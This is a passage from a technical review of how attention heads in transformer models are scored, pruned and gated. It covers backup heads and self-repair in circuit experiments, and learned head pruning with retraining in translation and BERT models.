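Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, derived a score from a mathematical model of how attention networks learn. An attention path is a choice of one head in each layer, so two layers of four heads have 16 paths, and each head lies on four of them. Multiplying the value and readout matrices along a path gives its effective weights. For two paths π and π′, the theory predicts how strongly their effective weights overlap after training, a quantity it calls U. A head's score adds up the size of U over all pairs of paths that run through it:

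sₕ = Σ |U(π, π′)|

A head scores high if its paths carry large weights or work closely together. To make the equations solvable, the theory leaves out feed-forward blocks and the residual connections between layers. It also assumes that every layer computes its attention weights from the original input, and it takes the query and key matrices as given.

Tiberi and colleagues tested the score on an eight-head network of this simplified kind that matched images by class. The loss from removing each head roughly followed its score, and removing the two lowest-scoring heads barely affected accuracy on the kind of images used in training. They calculated the scores from 600 training examples, although the network had trained on 528,000. These results are encouraging for the theory, but a network with eight heads and no feed-forward blocks provides weak evidence about language models.

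### Separating heads that help, hinder or do not matter

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fitted all the gates of a language model at once, each to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike Voita and colleagues, they kept all of the model's own weights frozen. The fit minimizes

−Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σₕ σ⁻¹(Gₕ)

The first term is the model's loss on the correct text y after the prompt x, with gates G. In the second, σ⁻¹ increases with the gate, so a positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. The researchers limited this push so that it would mostly move gates that make little difference to the loss.

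The gates were first fitted without pressure in either direction. They were then fitted twice more from that starting point, once under pressure to keep heads, which gives each gate's final value G⁺, and once under pressure to remove them, which gives G⁻.

| Kind of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: it helps | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering: it hinders | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
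| Irrelevant: it makes little difference | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

With a minimum score of 0.5, 63% of heads in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were irrelevant for syntax questions and 65% for common-sense questions. For mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating.

Nam and colleagues checked the labels by switching heads off in order of each score. The probability of the correct text fell when they switched off facilitating heads, stayed about the same for irrelevant ones and rose for interfering ones. This shows that the labels hold for full removal as well as partial gating. However, the check is not very independent, because they had fitted the gates to raise that same probability.

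Causal mediation provided a more independent comparison. This method restores a head's normal output in a run on a corrupted prompt. Heads that restored the correct behaviour also had much higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, the researchers used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head could look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in another.

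### How far the scores agree

Michel and colleagues got worse results when they pruned heads in order of their directly measured single-removal effects than when they used the gradient score. One likely reason is noise, since most single removals changed the BLEU score by less than the test could reliably detect. Another is that the direct score does not account for pairs of heads that duplicate each other, so a pruning order based on it will soon remove both.

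Shapley values take such combinations into account. In Held and Yang's experiment, pruning heads by Shapley value gave an accuracy 0.6 points higher than pruning by the gradient score, averaged over all stages. The advantage was 12.2 points with 44% of the heads left, but the gradient score did better with fewer than 20% left, when neither model was much better than guessing.

Gradient-based rankings of heads agree only partly between tasks. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues found positive and statistically significant rank correlations between every pair of tasks, but with 4,608 heads even a correlation of 0.04 is significant. ReCoRD, a reading test with long passages, had a correlation of only 0.13 with two shorter tests, COPA and Winogrande. Within the same task, rankings computed with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt had average correlations of 0.37 to 0.41.

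The rankings agreed more closely at the top. The 30% of heads that scored highest on ReCoRD included 71% of the top heads for COPA and 76% of those for Winogrande, compared with 30% expected by chance. These overlaps are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.13, because an overlap of 71% would produce a correlation of about 0.37 even if the order within the top group and within the rest were random.

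Head rankings carry over fairly well from pretraining to fine-tuned tasks. Chiang and Chen kept just enough of RoBERTa-Large's highest-scoring heads for the model to reach 75% of its full performance at filling in hidden words, its original training task. These heads, less than half of the total, included over 90% of the heads that each of four fine-tuned tasks needed for 90% of full performance. A random half would include about 50%.

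Nam and colleagues also found similar results across different sizes of Llama 3, with correlations of at least 0.95 between models. But the models have different numbers of heads, so these correlations can only compare how the scores are distributed. They don't show that corresponding heads do the same job.

Repeating the same fit with different random seeds gave the least stable result. For syntax, about 70% of the heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Results for mathematics were more stable, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run, depending on the model.

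Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that the models contain many sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task. Duplicated heads would produce this pattern. When the fitting favors removing heads, only one of the pair has to be kept, so one is labeled facilitating and the other irrelevant. Another seed may reverse the labels. The same could happen with a head and its backup. Some of the variation may also be noise in the fitting, and the counts alone do not show how much.

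### A good pruning order is not an account of what heads do

A pruning order only has to rank the heads that can safely be removed together ahead of the rest. When two heads are duplicates, one can be pruned without any loss, but it would be wrong to conclude that the pruned head did nothing in the intact model.

Pruning by quite different rankings can also work equally well. Bansal and colleagues removed up to half of the heads in OPT-66B, and accuracy on COPA and Winogrande hardly changed whether they used the task's own ranking or the one from ReCoRD. With 70% of heads removed, the ReCoRD ranking did much worse on both tasks. But on ReCoRD itself, the average ranking over all 14 tasks did better at 70% than ReCoRD's own. If a ranking averaged over many tasks can beat a task's own, success at pruning is poor evidence that a ranking describes how the model does that task.

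Finding out what a head does takes a different kind of experiment from scoring its importance. Relevance propagation singled out the rare-word head, but Voita and colleagues examined its attention weights to learn what it attends to. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their gates identify important heads without showing what those heads compute.

Gates can also be fitted to preserve one ability while destroying another. For example, a prompt can tell a model to turn singular nouns into plurals with either an instruction or ten solved examples. Gates fitted on five other tasks to disable instruction following cut accuracy on instruction prompts from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on prompts with solved examples fell only from 98% to 92%. At least some heads are therefore necessary for following the instruction but largely unnecessary for using the examples. The reverse experiment separated the two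 abilities less cleanly. Gates fitted to disable learning from examples cut accuracy on example prompts to 0%, but they also cut accuracy on instruction prompts from 98% to 21%.

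## Circuit experiments and backup heads

A circuit is the set of components that together produce a behaviour. In a circuit experiment, researchers pick one narrow behaviour, intervene on individual heads and measure the model's logits, the raw scores that possible next tokens get before the softmax turns them into probabilities. This can show how the remaining components react when a head is missing, which benchmark pruning can't do because it gives one score for a whole test.

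Apart from a final normalization step, each logit is a sum of contributions from all the model's components, so researchers can see how much each component added even when the model doesn't change its answer.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

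Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching to find the heads that directly affect the model's answer. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. They kept the other heads' original outputs. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect.

Three of these heads, the name movers, raised the logit difference and gave an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name. Their weights copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover's value and output matrices, it was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

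Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, although they had expected the change to break the behaviour. When they repeated path patching on the altered model, other heads were now writing the correct name.

They called eight of these heads backup name movers. The number depends partly on their cut-off, because they counted every head with an effect above 2% that was not in the circuit's other groups. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to the repeated name. After the removal, both negative name movers opposed the correct name less, and one began to favour it.

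The backups were already partly active before the removal. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own prompts, where the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed that some of the backups also copy names on ordinary text with nothing removed. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role in this task, not a special kind of head. The same caution applies to the name movers. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the model's weights to confirm that they copy names, but found that each also implements many other relations between words.

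Gong and colleagues tested whether the model needs the backups' larger contribution by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the name movers alone were removed, so the backups' response does account for part of the behaviour. This additional drop was only about half the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components compensated for the freeze.

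### Direct and total effect

A head can change a logit by writing to it directly or by changing what later components do. McGrath and colleagues separate the two using definitions from causal inference. The total effect of replacing a head's output is the change in the logit when all later components can respond to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its original output.

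Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 3.0 logits directly and its replacement contributes nothing, so ΔDE is −3.0. If the logit falls by 1.0, self-repair is −1.0 − (−3.0) = 2.0, which is the net amount that changes in other components added to the logit.

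That figure alone doesn't show that another head took over the work. A later component may have been cancelling part of the head's output, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the head is removed, the component stops because there is nothing left to cancel. The table uses invented numbers to compare erasure with a backup head and a duplicated head.

| Situation | Removed head | Other component, before | Other component, after | Total, before | Total, after | Self-repair |
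|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Erasure | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Duplicated head | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The backup and the erasing component produce the same drop of 1.0 and the same self-repair. But the model keeps most of the contribution to the answer in the backup case and loses all of it in the erasure case. A duplicated head produces no self-repair because the other copy was already contributing in full.

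This measure of self-repair works best for heads near the end of the network. A head that detects the repeated name and passes this on to later heads has little direct effect on the output, so the measure can't detect whether another head would replace it.

### Compensation in larger models and on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They removed whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with ones sampled from 15 other prompts.

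In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the removal, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal.

When McGrath and colleagues removed layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed layer accounted for 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated. Attention did more of the compensating when earlier layers were removed, but at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward blocks erasing less, not from other heads taking over the lost work.

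Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of layers and used ordinary training text instead of facts. They also used resampling, and they tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the average repair was almost never complete.

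The amount of compensation also varied greatly from token to token. For the same head in Pythia-410M, later components sometimes compensated for almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. McGrath and colleagues had also found noisy results when they replaced whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that this drastic intervention caused the noise, but their own results for single heads suggest that it didn't.

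### How normalization produces self-repair

Some of the compensation involves no other head or feed-forward block. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later components except this normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive

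Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where "logit" is the correct token's original logit. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component changed its output. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, because it applies to the whole logit and the head supplied only a small part of that.

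The replacement value affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found a ratio above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation. With zero ablation, removing a different head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though that head had been helping to raise it.

Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into changes in later heads, changes in later feed-forward blocks and a remainder that they attribute to normalization. They estimate that normalization compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity whenever repair is incomplete. Before averaging, they set negative percentages to 0 and those above 100 to 100. With data this noisy, setting negative values to 0 tends to inflate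 the average. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

A few neurons in the feed-forward blocks did much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each block, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron in the last block made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of the head that Rushing and Nanda removed. Many of these neurons were erasing the head's output before the removal. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

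In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head suppresses that prediction, which keeps the model from being overconfident about copying. When a name mover is removed, the head has less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to this effect.

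### Dropout in training

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had caused the backup behaviour, since a network trained with dropout benefits from having substitutes for its components. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a model trained without any dropout, and it still showed the Hydra effect. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, although dropout might strengthen the effect in models that use it. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

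It is harder to explain why a model trained without dropout would learn to compensate, since no head goes missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break a component, which would favor networks with substitutes. They offer no evidence for this "natural dropout" and say it needs further research.

The structure of the training text may also matter. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) found the Hydra effect in models trained on hierarchically structured artificial text and in the ordinary language model OLMo-1B, but not in an N-gram model, whose statistics describe only short runs of neighbouring tokens. These results suggest that compensation depends on what the model has to learn, but they don't show whether compensation is useful.

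### Learned function or side effect

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. They came to doubt this because normalization, which divides by the size of the residual stream, masks part of the effect of removing heads even though it is not a response to their removal.

They also propose a more general explanation, iterative inference, which they call speculative. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to make the same correction, in which case the earliest one makes it and leaves nothing for the later ones to correct. If the early head is removed, the error is still there when a later head reads the stream, so the later head corrects it.

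Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. This amounts to zeroing every component in between, so it is also an ablation and does not show how the undisturbed model behaves. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, as if its work were already done. However, they had the impression that the model does not compensate at all for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

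Later layers counteract earlier ones in undisturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern of this kind after 5% of training, but the pattern had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. The correction also became stronger or weaker with the preceding layer's output. Removing that output would therefore remove the correction too, which an experimenter would record as self-repair.

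Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two without it, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the strongest case that compensation is a side effect. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ in steps, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between its values for true and false) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). At each step they measured the contribution E of later units, which were neurons or parts of heads. It roughly followed a straight line:

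E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would instead give a flat line and then a rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the indirect-object task followed a straight line, all seven with negative slopes.

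Ahmad and colleagues conclude that removing a component releases an opposition that was already present. The straight line is good evidence against a mechanism that detects damage, but a negative slope doesn't by itself show opposition. In the table above, as the signal disappears, the erasing component goes from −2.0 to 0 and the backup goes from 0 to 2.0. Both have a slope of −2.0 and differ only in their constant. Gong and colleagues found that the backup name movers' direct contributions were positive before the removal and larger after it, which fits a head that contributes more as the name movers contribute less. The units that Ahmad and colleagues selected also had to promote or suppress words related to truth, and the main results come from one task with a one-word answer.

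They found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results are compatible because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on the opposite statement may not.

The evidence suggests that compensation for removed heads is a side effect of mechanisms that already operate in intact models. These include normalization, suppression of copied tokens and correction between layers, each of which can compensate when a component is removed. Some of these mechanisms are learned, but the model learned to correct or restrain its predictions. None of these experiments shows that training rewarded a model for coping with missing heads.

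### Consequences for importance scores

Compensation lowers the score a head gets when it alone is removed. In the backup example, the head supplies all 3.0 logits, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.0. A gradient may have the same problem, because it includes the response of later components. If the backup's contribution rises linearly as the head's gate g closes, the total is 3g + 2(1 − g) = 2 + g, and the slope is 1. The slope would stay at 3 only if the backup contributed nothing until the head was nearly gone.

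The backup's own score can be even more misleading. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have identical outputs, gradients and single-removal effects in the intact model, so no score based on these can distinguish them. They measure how much removing each head changes the output, first with the name movers present and then with them removed, and rank heads by the increase in this effect.

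They compared methods by the probability that each ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.94, and holding normalization fixed raised this to 0.98. In the intact model, removing single heads scored 0.60 and the best gradient-based method scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 0.40, so it was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged model.

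A researcher must name the main heads before using the method, and its results are weaker in other settings. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected always did better than random ones at completing a circuit, but they beat a simple choice of the next most likely heads in only five.

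Gradients can miss the importance of a group of components even when there is no known backup. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting a sequence. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from removing each one separately.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is less serious for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. But heads near the cut-off may be misclassified. On a narrow task, the repair can also be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

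To test a claim that a head is redundant, an experimenter can measure its direct effect in the intact model, then remove it while holding later components at their original outputs to see whether they had been compensating. Removing heads together provides further evidence. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Even a circuit that includes the backups may be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their 26-head circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But a search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

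## Learning which heads to switch off during further training

The compensation in circuit experiments happens within a single run, with all weights fixed. If a model keeps training as it loses heads, the remaining weights can also change. Voita and colleagues used this approach to learn which heads to remove. They took fully trained translation models, put a gate on every head they wanted to test, and continued training with a penalty on open gates.

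### A price for every open gate

The penalty should count the gates that are not exactly zero, a quantity known as the L₀ norm. Penalizing the size of the gates would not work as well, because the other weights are training too. Training could shrink a gate from 1 to 0.1 and make the head's output matrix ten times larger, which would reduce a size penalty without changing the head's contribution. The L₀ penalty is the same for both gate values.

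But training by gradients can't use a count directly. The count changes only at the moment a gate reaches zero, and everywhere else its slope is zero, so it gives no direction in which to move the gate. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by making each gate random and penalizing the probability that it is open, which changes smoothly. They draw the gate from what they call the Hard Concrete distribution:

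u = a random number between 0 and 1

s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + a) / β)

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a separately for each gate, and β controls how strongly the values of s gather near 0 and 1. The last line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Louizos and colleagues use this stretch in their illustration, with a = 0 and β = 0.5. With those values, u = 0.1 gives a gate of 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.5 and u = 0.9 gives 1. About 23% of draws give exactly 0 and another 23% give exactly 1.

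The probability that the gate is open has a simple formula:

P(g > 0) = sigmoid(a − β log(0.1 / 1.1))

For β = 0.5 this is about sigmoid(a + 1.2), or 77% at a = 0 and 2% at a = −5. Voita and colleagues added these probabilities to the ordinary training loss:

L = translation loss + λ Σₕ P(gₕ > 0)

They drew new gate values for every batch of training text. All the randomness comes from u, so backpropagation can calculate how the loss changes with a. Closing a gate lowers L only if the translation loss rises by less than the coefficient λ, so a higher λ generally leaves fewer heads.

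Nearly all gates became almost certainly closed or almost certainly open, even though the penalty doesn't reward fully open gates. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise. A gate whose parameter *a* is near 0 takes a different value in every batch, so later layers can't rely on the head's output. Moving *a* far up or down steadies the gate at 1 or 0, respectively. For testing, the researchers could therefore set every gate to 0 or 1 and run an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

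Because of this penalty, training tends to keep only one of two duplicate heads, as with the gates of Nam and colleagues, so a closed gate does not mean the head was doing nothing.

### Results for the encoder

Voita and colleagues ran their main experiments on models that translated English into Russian. They put gates only on the encoder's 48 self-attention heads, eight in each of six layers. They continued to train the encoder's weights, including its feed-forward blocks, and kept the decoder's weights frozen.

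With 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, the model could lose 38 of the 48 heads and stay within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. With film subtitles, cutting the model to four heads lowered its score by 0.25 BLEU. Four heads can occupy at most four layers, so at least two of the six encoder layers had no attention heads left.

Michel and colleagues had also kept about a fifth of the encoder's self-attention heads in an English-French model, but they did not retrain it, and it lost around 6 BLEU. Retraining probably accounts for much of the gap, though the models, languages and methods of choosing heads also differ.

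### Which kinds of attention survived

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all 144 heads of the model and varied λ. The table gives the number of heads left and the resulting BLEU scores.

| Training text | Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Cross-attention | All heads | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 | 29.6 |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 75 | 29.62 |
| WMT | 12 | 21 | 25 | 58 | 29.36 |
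| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 36 | 29.06 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 26 | 28.90 |
| Subtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 | 32.4 |
| Subtitles | 27 | 31 | 46 | 104 | 32.24 |
| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 61 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 28 | 32.27 |

Encoder self-attention lost the most heads at every stage. Cross-attention kept the most in every pruned model but one, which fits Michel and colleagues' finding that translation breaks down soonest when cross-attention heads are removed. Decoder self-attention mattered almost as much as cross-attention on WMT, where sentences average 24 tokens, but much less on subtitles, where they average eight.

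In the decoder, the lower layers tended to keep self-attention heads and the higher layers to keep cross-attention heads. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers mostly model the target language while the higher ones draw on the source sentence. This would help explain why Michel and colleagues' model depended heavily on its last cross-attention layer.

### What the surviving heads attend to

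The subtitle of the paper by Voita and colleagues claims that "specialized heads do the heavy lifting" and that the rest can be pruned. They assigned heads to three roles by looking at where each one puts its largest attention weight:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was the token just before or just after.
- A syntactic head picks out the word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's object, at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
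- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens, like the first-layer head described under importance scores. Every model had one, and the role had no numerical threshold.

An automatic parser labeled the grammatical relations. In the WMT model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The evidence is weaker for other relations. In the subtitles model, the best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 81% of the time, against 80% for the baseline.

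A model trained on subtitles and pruned to 17 encoder heads still had heads in all of these roles. Voita and colleagues report that the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be pruned. With fewer heads, positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

The claim about specialized heads needs two qualifications. Several heads in the full model tracked the same relation, so pruning down to four heads must have removed some specialized heads too. Functions also move between heads, so a surviving head's role may be new. The chart of surviving heads groups them by role but does not track each head from the full model to the pruned one, so it can't show how many had the same role before pruning.

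### Fixing the number of heads in advance

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, reran this method on BERT and found λ hard to tune. Raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of surviving heads from 30 to 11. Sometimes a higher λ left more heads rather than fewer, and no value, however small, left more than 117 of the 144.

Their own method takes the number of heads to keep, K, as an input. Each head has a learned score wₕ. The method adds random noise to the scores and selects the K highest, but a hard selection would again have no useful slope. Li and colleagues replace it with K softmaxes in succession:

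r⁽¹⁾ = w + noise

g⁽ᵏ⁾ = softmax(r⁽ᵏ⁾ / τ)

r⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ᵏ⁾ + log(1 − g⁽ᵏ⁾)

Each softmax divides a total weight of 1 among the heads, giving more to those with higher scores. The third line lowers the score of any head that has just received a large share, so the next softmax gives most of its weight to other heads. A head's gate is the sum of its K shares, and the gates add up to K. The temperature τ falls during training, which concentrates the weight from each softmax on a single head until the gates are close to 0 or 1.

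Li and colleagues used this selection in two ways. They either froze a trained model's weights and learned only the scores, or trained the scores and weights together. They also reran the gradient ranking of Michel and colleagues without retraining. The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI for BERT, which has 144 heads, and BLEU for a German-English translation model with 72 heads.

| Model | Heads left | Gradient ranking, frozen | Learned scores, frozen | Voita and colleagues' gates, trained | Learned scores, trained |
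|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| BERT | 24 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| BERT | 12 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 76.9 | 79.7 |
| BERT | 4 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Translation | 60 | 11.2 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| Translation | 24 | 0.1 | 20.4 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Translation | 12 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 32.3 | 32.7 |
| Translation | 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 29.1 | 30.3 |

When the weights are frozen, the choice of heads matters a lot. Removing 12 of the translation model's 72 heads by gradient ranking lowered BLEU to 11.2, while removing 12 chosen by learned scores lowered it only a little. A gradient-based test can therefore seriously underestimate how many heads a trained network doesn't need.

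The two methods that train the weights perform much more similarly. Li and colleagues found theirs better when fewer than a sixth of the heads remained. On BERT, it scored higher at every size they tested from 36 heads down to two. But they had to reopen or close some of the other method's gates afterwards to reach the chosen number of heads, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. The results are also noisy. A simpler variant with a hard selection scored 73.8% with 12 heads and 78.9% with 11.

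### Were the surviving heads important before retraining?

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes learned pruning as a method that "automatically identifies which heads are essential". This is true only of the retrained network, and the gap between the frozen and trained columns suggests how much that network can differ from the original.

With 12 heads and frozen weights, BERT reached at most 56% accuracy, where guessing gives about 33%. When the weights were trained as well, BERT with 12 heads reached 80%, about 5.5 points below the full model. The search with frozen weights may have missed a better set of 12, but no one found 12 heads that came close to the full model's accuracy without further training.

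The translation results are less informative on this point, despite the larger gap, because the gates were present throughout training. The heads that were kept had never been part of a finished 72-head network. The results do show how much the remaining weights can learn. With one head left in the entire network, the translation model still scored 20.6 BLEU, and BERT with one head was right 62% of the time.

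Retraining can raise the score without giving any head a new role. Zeroing many heads shifts the input to later layers, as earlier sections described, and a little training may be enough for those layers to adjust. The results with frozen weights therefore don't measure how much the removed heads contributed.

Li and colleagues also found that when they pruned BERT to 12 heads, the selected set changed for the first 14,000 training steps and then stayed fixed, while accuracy continued to improve. The method thus selects heads while their weights are still changing, then fine-tunes the selected ones.

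In the unpruned models of Voita and colleagues, relevance propagation had already ranked positional heads among the most important, so it is likely that some specialized heads survived because the original network depended on them. The original training also helped in some way, since models trained from scratch with the same numbers of heads scored lower. These results don't show whether any particular surviving head kept its original function or learned a new one. To find out, an experimenter would have to label every head's function before pruning and track it through retraining.

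### A failed repetition

Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, tried the method on English-German translation with Voita and colleagues' code and training scripts. Their full model scored 30.3 BLEU on average over three test sets. It lost 0.3 BLEU with 22% of its heads removed, 2.0 with 53% removed and 4.3 with 67% removed. They continued training for as long as the original training had taken and tried other learning rates and schedules, but the scores did not recover.

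Other groups had much better results with learned gates.

| Study | Languages | Heads before | Heads after | Share removed | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | English-Russian | 144 | 58 | 60% | −0.24 |
| Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* | English-German | 144 | 56 | 61% | −0.18 |
| Hsu, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation* | English-German | 112 | 37 | 67% | −0.2 |
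| Li and colleagues, rerun of Voita and colleagues' method | German-English | 72 | 24 | 67% | about −1.1 |
| Behnke and Heafield | English-German | 144 | about 68 | 53% | −2.0 |
| Behnke and Heafield | English-German | 144 | about 48 | 67% | −4.3 |

Two of the successes were also on English-German, so the language pair can't be the explanation. One of them, by Kim and colleagues, used a model with the same number of heads. Their gates, however, involve no randomness. Each gate is 1 if a learned number is positive and 0 otherwise, plus a correction of less than 0.00001 added only to give the gate a usable slope. Their penalty also depends on the distance from a target size, so it disappears once the network is small enough.

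Hsu and colleagues used Hard Concrete gates with the same kind of penalty as the original study. But they trained on translations produced by larger models, which are more uniform than human translations and so easier to learn. Their network also had twelve encoder layers and only one decoder layer, and 74 of the 75 heads they removed came from the encoder, where removing heads seems to do the least harm. Behnke and Heafield report only the overall share of heads removed in their failed attempt, so it is unclear whether their models lost too many cross-attention heads.

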